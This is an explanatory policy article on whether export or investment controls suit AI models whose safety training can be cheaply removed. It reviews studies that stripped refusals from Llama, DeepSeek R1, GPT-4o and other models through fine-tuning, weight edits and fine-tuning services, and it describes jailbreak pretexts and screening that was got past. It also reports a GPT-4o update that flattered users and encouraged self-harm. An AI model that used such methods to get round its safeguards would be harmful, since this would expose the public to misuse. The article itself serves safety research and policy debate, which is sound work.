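# Should AI models whose safety training can be cheaply removed face export or investment controls?

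## What does it mean to unlock an AI model?

Unlocking an AI model means changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests but keeps most of its abilities. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or computer break-ins. Anyone who has a model's weights can undo that training cheaply, and several developers now let anyone download the weights of very capable models. Some people therefore argue that governments should impose export controls on such models or restrict investment in the companies that make them. Others say that nobody has shown how much danger unlocking adds, and that controls would hurt openly published models without stopping a determined user.

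### How a model gets its abilities

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights plus a few other learned numbers), according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

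At the start, the weights are random numbers and the model produces gibberish. In the main training run, or pre-training, the developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with the real continuation. The software then adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program is easier for a model that has picked up some chemistry or programming, so the model gains these abilities as it learns to predict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who copies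 the trained weights gets the result of that spending and pays only for storage and the computers needed to run the model.

Pre-training yields a base model, which does little but continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further to behave like an assistant, a stage called post-training. Some of this training also adds ability. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, which includes rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics and coding. Research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most core knowledge still comes from pre-training. The balance probably varies by subject. Knowledge of biology comes mostly from pre-training, while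 skill at breaking into computers, which draws on long coding tasks, may owe a good deal to post-training.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what stays behind

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers may train the model on examples of these requests paired with refusals. They may also ask human raters to score the model's answers, then adjust its weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they collect trick prompts that have worked and train the model to withstand them.

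Some questions are dual-use, meaning they have both innocent and harmful uses. A parent worried about a young child might ask how to read the messages on someone else's phone without their noticing, and so might a stalker. A model with its safety fine-tuning intact might decline to explain covert surveillance and suggest parental controls that the child knows about. An unlocked copy, which contains the same information about phones, would give the instructions to anyone who asked.

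That information survives because safety fine-tuning rewards a model for refusing, which it can learn to do without losing anything it knows. Removing knowledge is much harder. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found it difficult to remove or even substantially modify what a model has already learned. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), wrote that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. They wrote that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and that a little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

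An experiment with two older models fits this account. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), Henderson, Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on a handful of harmful examples. The models then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including requests for malicious software, although the examples did not cover those tasks. So few examples could hardly have taught a model to write malware. The researchers concluded that the training had removed the guardrails from undesirable behaviour the models were already capable of, rather than adding new behaviour.

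In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked inside chat models to test whether a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can still tell them from harmless ones. They made 138 further-trained versions of eight models, using only ordinary data such as general instructions and school mathematics problems. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. One model refused a request for help with a crime, but answered the same request after brief training on everyday instructions.

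For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple statistical test that uses the model's internal activity to score a request as harmful or harmless. They then applied it unchanged to the further-trained versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last point before the model begins its answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation, compared with 87 percent in the versions that still refused. The versions with weakened refusal still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on their answers.

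A probe shows what information a model's internal activity contains, but not whether the model uses it. The study also concerns refusals that faded by accident, and it measures the recognition of harm rather than the ability to cause it. But Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found much the same at the end of the request after training on openly harmful material. Together with the older experiment, this makes a good case that safety fine-tuning mostly affects whether a model uses its abilities and removes few of them.

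### Unlocking, jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Public debate often conflates three ways of getting past a model's restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "jailbreaking" for bypassing the built-in safeguards of models with published weights, and Henderson and colleagues call a model "jailbroken" when its weights have been changed. The three methods are worth distinguishing because they differ in who can use them and whether the developer can respond.

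Unlocking a model changes its weights. The usual method is to train it further on examples in which it complies, until its tendency to refuse fades. People with the weights can also edit them directly. Cao and colleagues cite research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which an edit can suppress. Either way the change lasts, so the unlocked model answers the phone question in plain words every time, and its owner can copy the file and pass it on.

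Users can sometimes unlock a model without having its weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy without receiving it. Henderson and colleagues unlocked GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries much the same risk as an open one. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines now offers its model Inkling through such a service, Tinker, and also publishes the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that the problem reaches closed models but adds that removing safety training is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The point about reversibility seems right, because a company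 that runs a fine-tuning service still holds the altered copy and can delete it.

A jailbreak works through the prompt, without changing the weights. The user might present the phone question as research for a novel, or split it into smaller parts that each look harmless. This takes no special equipment and can work on any model that accepts text, whoever runs it. A jailbreak affects only the conversation it is used in, and a developer who learns of a successful trick can train the next version against it. But people keep finding new tricks. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and find that success rates are falling but remain relatively high.

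A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests to a model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks the ones it judges dangerous, so the phone question might never reach the model. It protects the model only while the operator keeps it running. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out, a step that Casper and colleagues call trivial. This does not unlock the model, because the refusals trained into its weights remain.

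How many of these layers a person has to get past depends on who runs the model. Someone trying to jailbreak a model on a company's servers may have to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier. Someone who unlocks a model through a fine-tuning service may still face a classifier that checks its outputs. On a downloaded copy, the only obstacle left is the refusals trained into the weights, which unlocking removes.

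### What the developer still controls

People can use a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or another provider, without receiving the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The press often calls such models "open source", but Özcan and colleagues point out that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code.

Critics of open release and at least some of the companies that practise it agree on the split in control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. Their account of what a developer gives up largely matches that of Casper and colleagues.

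| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider can inspect use on its own servers | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers |
| Banning a user | The provider closes the account | A downloaded copy needs no account |
| Running a safety classifier | The provider applies it to every user | Each operator decides whether to use one |
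| Repairing a fault | The provider changes the model for everyone | The developer issues a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawing the model | The provider stops serving it | The developer can take down its own page, but existing copies keep working |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Thinking Machines concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that open models carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible.

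Other companies keep some control over a model after its developer releases the weights. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can remove a model. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual bad actors, though motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model to paying customers can monitor them much as any host would, but a customer who objects can download the weights instead.

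A model's size also limits who can unlock it. Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of unlocking frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one capable team can unlock a model and publish the result for everyone else, which weakens this protection. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

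Some jailbreaks work on hosted models, and a thief who stole a hosted model's weights could unlock it like any other model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Base models, which have nothing to unlock

Many developers publish a base model alongside the finished assistant. Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K2 in 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that the company offered Kimi-K2-Base to researchers and builders who wanted full control over fine-tuning, and Kimi-K2-Instruct, the post-trained version, for general chat. Meta and Alibaba have also released base versions of Llama and Qwen.

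A base model of this kind has never had safety fine-tuning, so it has no trained refusals to remove. Given the phone question, it might continue the text as an internet forum thread, including replies that answer the question. It is also harder to use and lacks any skills the developer added in post-training, which may explain the modest demand. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K2* (2025), showed about 4,700 downloads for the base version and some 96,000 for the original Instruct version. But a skilled user can train a base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse anything, and the result is much like an unlocked assistant. If a law considered only how easily someone could remove a model's safety training, regulators would have nothing to measure in a base model.

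### Export controls and investment restrictions

Export and investment controls are aimed at the people who supply a model or finance its developer, not at the person who unlocks it.

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which items need a licence. They apply to whoever makes the transfer, even inside the country, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as a "deemed export". The government's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American items without a licence.

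An outbound investment restriction limits where a country's own investors may put their money. The US Treasury's rule applies to American persons and companies. It bans some investments in firms with ties to China that work on AI, quantum computing or semiconductors, and requires investors to report others (McDermott Will & Schulte, *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act*, 2026). Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025 through the COINS Act, which will extend it to more technologies and more countries, including Russia and Iran, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). HSF Kramer (2026) expects the Treasury to issue new regulations by March 2027.

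## Why would ease of unlocking justify controls?

The case for controls starts from a price. If anyone can strip out a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, a developer who publishes a model that refuses has, for practical purposes, published one that doesn't. A government that would object to a powerful model with no safeguards at all then has reason to object to this one too. But it takes several more steps to get from cheap unlocking to an export licence or an investment ban. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

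1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training cheaply.
2. The unlocked model makes possible serious harm that other available tools do not.
3. Nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them.
4. A control would keep the model from people who would misuse it.
5. The control's benefits would exceed its costs.

The argument for controls holds only if all of these premises are true. For example, if a poisoner could get the same help from a search engine, it hardly matters that the model is cheap to unlock or that its weights will stay in circulation permanently.

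### The 2023 papers

The argument took shape in autumn 2023, in a handful of papers and posts by people at or close to Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked on Llama 2-Chat, whose weights Meta had released for download that July. Meta had hired more than 350 people for one stage of the model's safety training alone. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a mid-sized version for less than $200. They estimated that the computing to train that version from scratch had cost about $550,000. They concluded that safety fine-tuning does not prevent misuse once the weights are public, and that developers had to take this into account before releasing anything. *unRLHF*, a shorter write-up by Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023), used the low cost of removal to argue against publishing weights at all.

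Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, also undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2-Chat model, using a single graphics processor. They describe the misuse risks from models at the time as limited, and ask developers to evaluate what fine-tuning could do to a model before they release it.

A 2023 LessWrong post with nearly the same title made the case more strongly. It called publishing weights "an act of irreversible proliferation", a phrase that likens model weights to nuclear material, and summed up its position as "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." The post, addressed to policymakers as well as AI companies, said that open weights help some safety research but argued that future releases would do more harm than good.

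That sentence combines two independent claims. Nobody could recall published weights even if unlocking them cost millions. Cheap removal matters because a downloaded copy has no other safeguard.

The Palisade paper gives much less attention to how much harm an unlocked model would add, or to the downsides of a restriction. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) covers these questions more fully. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders, because more people find and fix the faults. Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models grew more capable, because attackers can disable a model's safeguards and train in new dangerous skills, while defenders find its flaws slow to research and awkward to repair. They thought that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme risks,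 but expected some later ones to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They listed licensing as one way a government might prevent publication.

Others soon asked more directly for government action. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy urged the US government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Palisade Research itself asked for less when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, invited comments on a proposed rule in September 2024. Its five main recommendations covered matters such as protected channels for worried employees and company forecasts of dangerous capabilities. None would have required a licence to publish weights, but the proposed rule was about reporting, so the omission is weak evidence of what Palisade wanted.

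### An early reply

One reader of the LessWrong post agreed that publishing powerful models was reckless, but asked how much more harm an unlocked model would let someone do. The reader pointed out that someone who wants ransomware can invent an innocent pretext and have an ordinary public chatbot write the code. They suspected that unlocked models would offer a growing advantage, but could not tell whether it existed yet or was still a generation or two of models away.

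One of the post's authors replied that it is hard to invent a pretext for some requests, such as how to make anthrax. The author added that future chatbots might detect pretexts, and that a company can defend a hosted model far more easily than a published one. The reader accepted the anthrax example. Another commenter rejected the whole concern, arguing that current models only repeat what is already on the internet and that anyone with file-sharing software could get around a ban.

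The post concedes part of this in its explanation of why the experiment was safe to run, which says that the harm from a leaked model depends on which comparable models are already public. Other people had by then released versions of Llama 2 that would help with nearly anything, most of them made from the base model rather than the chat version. The post therefore rated the danger from the experiment's own unlocked copies as low. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to control one model among many.

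The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models single questions about terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the questioner stated a harmful purpose, and 42 percent of the time when the questioner asked for the same thing but claimed to be a researcher. Two models with their safety training deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

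A simple lie therefore gets past many refusals, and unlocking gets past much of the rest. The comparison is rough, though. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the 42 percent is weak evidence about the hosted chatbots the LessWrong reader had in mind, and two unlocked models are a small sample. The testers also didn't try again after a refusal, as a determined user would.

### Later evidence on each premise

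The claim that removal is cheap has held up best. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but in July 2026 nobody outside Moonshot AI could say whether safety training could be removed as easily from the newer Kimi K3. A tamper-resistant safeguard that worked would make the claim false, and several research groups are trying to build one.

Whether the unlocked model adds serious harm is much more contested. The usual measure is marginal risk. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, defines it as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) reviewed existing research on the main kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons,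 and found it insufficient to establish how much risk open models added.

Models have since become far more capable. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. Most of those models were hosted, but they are relevant here because open-weight developers have tended to catch up.

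In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). According to *Guardrails Under Test*, K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, and the public can use them only with those safeguards on. For an ordinary criminal, the relevant comparison is between K3 as downloaded and the American models with safeguards on, so K3's lower score is less reassuring than it first appears.

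Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. Özcan and colleagues start from this premise, although they favour something between full openness and closure. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from it too, and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. This limits the claim that a control would keep a model from misusers. Controls seem urgent because weights cannot be recalled, but for the same reason most controls are useless for models already released.

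The official American view has leaned towards openness. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* summarises the NTIA's 2024 advice to build the capacity to monitor the risks and not to restrict open weights immediately. Part of the dispute is whether something else could provide the benefits of openness. Seger and colleagues proposed staged releases and special access for researchers and auditors as partial substitutes. Neither would be much use to a university that wants to run a model on its own machines. Controls can also backfire. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that American export rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of such weapons.

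### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from a model being easy to unlock. The weaker one is that regulators should judge the model by what it can do unlocked, and give no credit for safeguards that a user can remove. The stronger one is that such a model deserves stricter control than equally capable models that are harder to unlock.

The weak conclusion has already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that pose serious risks to security or public health. The NTIA's *Glossary* records that the definition included models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks well, and that it applied even if the developer had added technical safeguards. The definition went further than the weak conclusion requires because it disregarded safeguards even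 on hosted models, where users may be unable to remove them.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The order that replaced it in this area, signed in June 2026, asks companies to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release but does not require licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the idea has survived in practice. When the British and American institutes compared closed models with Kimi K3, they switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what the models could do rather than which requests they would refuse.

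The strong conclusion is harder to defend, because a base model has no safeguards to remove and is at least as dangerous as an unlocked assistant of the same ability. A measure developed at FAR.AI, a research organisation, makes the difficulty plain. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* scores a model in two ways: its accuracy on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with. Multiplying them gives an estimate of the danger the model presents in use:

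effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this figure rises when testers remove the safeguards. In one test on Meta's Llama models, testers removed them by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model gets 70 percent of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. Once unlocked, it complies with 95 percent, which raises the figure to 0.665, so the safety gap is 0.63. A second model has the same knowledge, but its developer never trained it to refuse, and it complies with 95 percent of dangerous requests from the start. Its safety gap is zero because its figure is already 0.665, yet anyone who downloads either model can end up with the same dangerous capability.

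A regulator who accepted the weak conclusion would treat the two models alike, because the figure for both is 0.665. Stricter controls on models with a large safety gap would instead require a license for the chat model but not for the other. Developers would soon notice that they could avoid the rule by skipping safety training.

Kimi K3 comes close to being a real case. In tests, the institutes found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. There was apparently little left to unlock for that kind of work, so a rule based on ease of unlocking would have missed the problem.

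Defenders of the strong conclusion therefore need an extra premise, and the most promising one concerns incentives. If easily unlocked models needed a licence and durable ones did not, developers would have a reason to build safeguards that last. This could be right, but only if developers can build such safeguards without undue burden, and *Guardrails Under Test* claims that no open-weight developer has yet convincingly demonstrated one. The rule would also have to treat a model with no safeguards at least as strictly as one with flimsy safeguards. Such a rule would in effect give credit for durable protection, which is compatible with the weak conclusion.

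A second possible premise is that removable refusals mislead people. A company or ministry might adopt a model because it refuses harmful requests in a demonstration, without realising how easily those refusals can be removed. The danger is real, but publishing test results for the unlocked model would address it more directly than an export licence.

Developers can also respond by giving a model fewer dangerous capabilities to unlock. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data while keeping general coding skills. If this worked, an unlocked copy would be worse at hacking, although its refusals might be just as easy to remove. The weak conclusion already rewards a developer for this, but the strong conclusion, applied literally, would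 not.

### Who needs a model to be easy to unlock?

Even if the premises hold, the people who gain most from easy unlocking may not be the ones export and investment controls were designed to stop.

A government with a competent AI programme can fine-tune away a model's refusals whether the job costs $200 or $2 million, or train its own model without them. Published weights may still save it the expense of training a comparable model, but that benefit comes from the model's abilities and would be nearly the same if the refusals were very hard to remove. For a criminal gang or a lone extremist, the difference between $200 and $2 million could decide whether they have an unlocked model at all.

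*Guardrails Under Test* argues that small groups are a reason for concern. Sceptics have pointed out that terrorists tend to prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. The article argues that an unlocked model on a private computer fits that description well, and that nobody monitors how its owner uses it. Even the largest models, which few people could run at home, would become available to such groups if someone sold access to an unlocked copy from a permissive country.

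Export controls have mostly targeted things other than how easily a model's safety training can be removed. Cremean (2026), a law journal article on American controls, describes the concern as adversaries using American AI to increase their military and economic power. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, describes three years of American rules designed to slow China's AI development, and notes that a January 2025 rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but not published weights. In July 2026, a White House official attacked Moonshot over Kimi K3, accusing it of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, that is, training its own on their answers. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. The official objected to how a Chinese company had acquired its capabilities, not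 to how easily a criminal could remove the model's refusals.

Investment restrictions address the threat even less well. A ban on American investment in a Chinese developer may delay its next model, but a fraudster can still download the current one.

Export controls on open models also "do little to address domestic misuse", according to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. When an American extremist in Ohio downloads an American model, nothing goes abroad or to a foreign person.

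The best reply is that a licence requirement on publication would affect everyone. A developer who posts weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once and cannot check the nationality of each person who downloads them. If the law treated posting as an export and the government refused a licence, the developer could not post the weights at all, so the extremist in Ohio could not download them either. It would matter little that the law was originally aimed at foreign states, because the control would apply to all users, whether foreign or domestic, criminal or legitimate.

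Something like this has happened with hosted models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone.

The reply answers the objection that export controls could never reach a domestic misuser, but it does so by turning the export control into a general restriction on publishing. Such a restriction must be justified by public safety at home as well as rivalry abroad, and a government with that justification could regulate publication openly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. That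 duty would apply to an American release whether or not anyone abroad downloaded it.

A publication licence also binds only the developers a government can reach. The US government can stop an American company from posting weights, but it cannot require Moonshot, in Beijing, to get a licence. It could forbid Americans to use Chinese models, but people elsewhere would still download them, as *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out. A second article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would push much of the world towards Chinese models, in which case criminals would still have many models to choose from.

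The Chinese government is better placed to stop a Chinese release. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restricting exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. The draft classifies technology by function, and Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that can also attempt exploits, does not clearly fit either category.

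## How cheaply can safety training be removed?

Since 2023 several groups have removed the safety training from published models and recorded the resources they used, so the premise that this can be done cheaply is easier to check than the other premises of the argument for controls. A good test measures how much the removal cost, how far refusals fell, and whether the model kept its other abilities. The last measurement is easy to neglect, but it matters because a model that answers every request with nonsense has stopped refusing without being useful to a criminal.

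### The first results, 2023 and 2024

Palisade Research and people close to it produced three studies on removing safety training from Meta's Llama models. Gade and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues worked on Llama 2-Chat in 2023, and Volkov worked on Llama 3 in *Badllama 3* (2024). A label such as "13B" in a model's name gives its size, in this case 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Cost or time | Harmful requests refused | Abilities afterwards |
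|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (2023) | Under $200 | 99% before, 2% after | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) | Under $200 | 79% before, under 1% after | 62% before and 63% after on a broad knowledge exam |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | One minute on one graphics processor | Far fewer than before | Minimal loss on exam-style tests |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 30 minutes on one graphics processor | Far fewer than before | Minimal loss on exam-style tests |

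The altered 13B model refused a few of the 520 test instructions at the first attempt but answered all of them within three attempts. The times for Llama 3 come from newer methods. Volkov also tried the standard methods, which took 5 and 45 minutes and cost less than $0.50 and $2.50 in rented computing. Volkov estimates that the processor time for a job like this fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

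Some removals have cost even less. Henderson and colleagues used ten harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the training cost less than $0.20. Ten examples also worked on Llama-2-Chat, though perhaps less completely. Gade and colleagues, who cite the research behind this result, report that the method worked on 50 percent of test prompts for the smallest version.

Training on harmless examples also weakened these models' refusals, as it did in later experiments by Cao and colleagues, though less than training on harmful examples did. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a customer who adapts a model for a school app without realising that this also removes safety measures.

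### Newer models

Tests in 2025 and 2026 covered more developers and had much the same result. In February 2025 researchers at FAR.AI altered a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the month before. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model refused almost every harmful request before the change and very few afterwards. An AI judge's score for how specific and convincing the harmful answers were rose from at most 6 percent to over 80 percent.

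*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model failed against at least one method, including five to which researchers had added experimental defences. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on the same judge's scale, which here runs from 0 to 1. Training on harmless data again weakened refusals.

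The University of Waterloo's press release for the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, overstates this a little. The largest of the 21 models has 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored between 0.86 and 0.93 after alteration. Up to that size, there is no sign that bigger models resist alteration better.

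In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used free software to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's account in the Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests that the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI safety company, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models."

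The article gives no refusal rates or ability scores, so it is better evidence of how easy removal has become than of what the altered models can do. Alice works with AI developers on safety and so has some commercial reason to stress the problem, but the journalists removed Llama's safety training themselves.

The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The creator also claimed to have unlocked Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Two years earlier, by Volkov's count, a good unlocked version of Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear in public. The creator's figures are hard to check, and 13 million downloads could come from far fewer people, but other counts of altered models also run into the thousands. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) puts the number on Hugging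 Face at about 7,000. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by one of Alice's founders, also describes thousands of altered models with millions of downloads. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of unlocked versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

Most people who want an unlocked model can therefore download one instead of removing the safety training themselves, and they need only a computer that can run it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removal used to take time and deep expertise but became much more accessible within a few months. By October the topic was familiar enough for CBS News to publish a general explainer, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

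### One part in 3.5 million

Comparing the work of unlocking a model with the work of training it shows how small the job is. A standard estimate of training compute starts from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads during training. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations for each token: two when the model makes its prediction, and four when the software works out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

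6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Now take one graphics processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and run it for the 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, that Volkov needed:

10¹⁵ × 1,800 = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Dividing the first number by the second shows that removing the safety training took at most about one part in 3.5 million of the computing that went into the model. The same processor would need about 200 years to train Llama 3 70B from scratch. The true share was probably smaller, because the estimate assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the most that a leading chip of 2024 could manage in ordinary training, and real jobs run slower.

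The gap was narrower in 2023, but already large. Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing used to train Llama 2 13B cost more than 2,700 times what they spent removing its safety training.

These proportions matter for regulation because several rules cover models based on their training compute. A compute threshold can identify the developer of a large model but not someone who removes its safety training, because that person spends about as much on computing as a hobbyist.

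### Why so little work is enough

Unlocking changes whether a model uses its knowledge, so it needs none of the expensive work of pre-training. The model also doesn't have to learn how to answer, because it already explains chemistry and writes code for people with innocent questions. Safety fine-tuning added an exception for some requests, and unlocking extends the model's existing tendency to answer to those requests too. This would explain why ten harmful examples affected requests that looked nothing like them. It probably also explains why harmless training weakens refusals, since training a model to be helpful strengthens the same tendency.

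The small size of the change also suggests that it doesn't teach the model much new biology. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. Volkov's file, which switches off most refusals, is under 100 megabytes, less than 1/1,400 of that size.

If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals would not supply that knowledge, and someone would have to teach it. Some of the defences that researchers are testing rely on this. The low prices above are for removing refusals and would not apply to a model that lacked the knowledge.

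### Hosted models with fine-tuning services

This explanation applies no matter who holds the weights, and some models that people cannot download have the same weakness. Besides R1, Murphy and colleagues altered OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through the companies' own fine-tuning services. These were the strongest models that each company then offered for fine-tuning. All of them went from refusing almost all harmful requests to refusing very few, with harmfulness scores above 80 percent. Some of the services screened customers' training data, but the researchers got past the screening.

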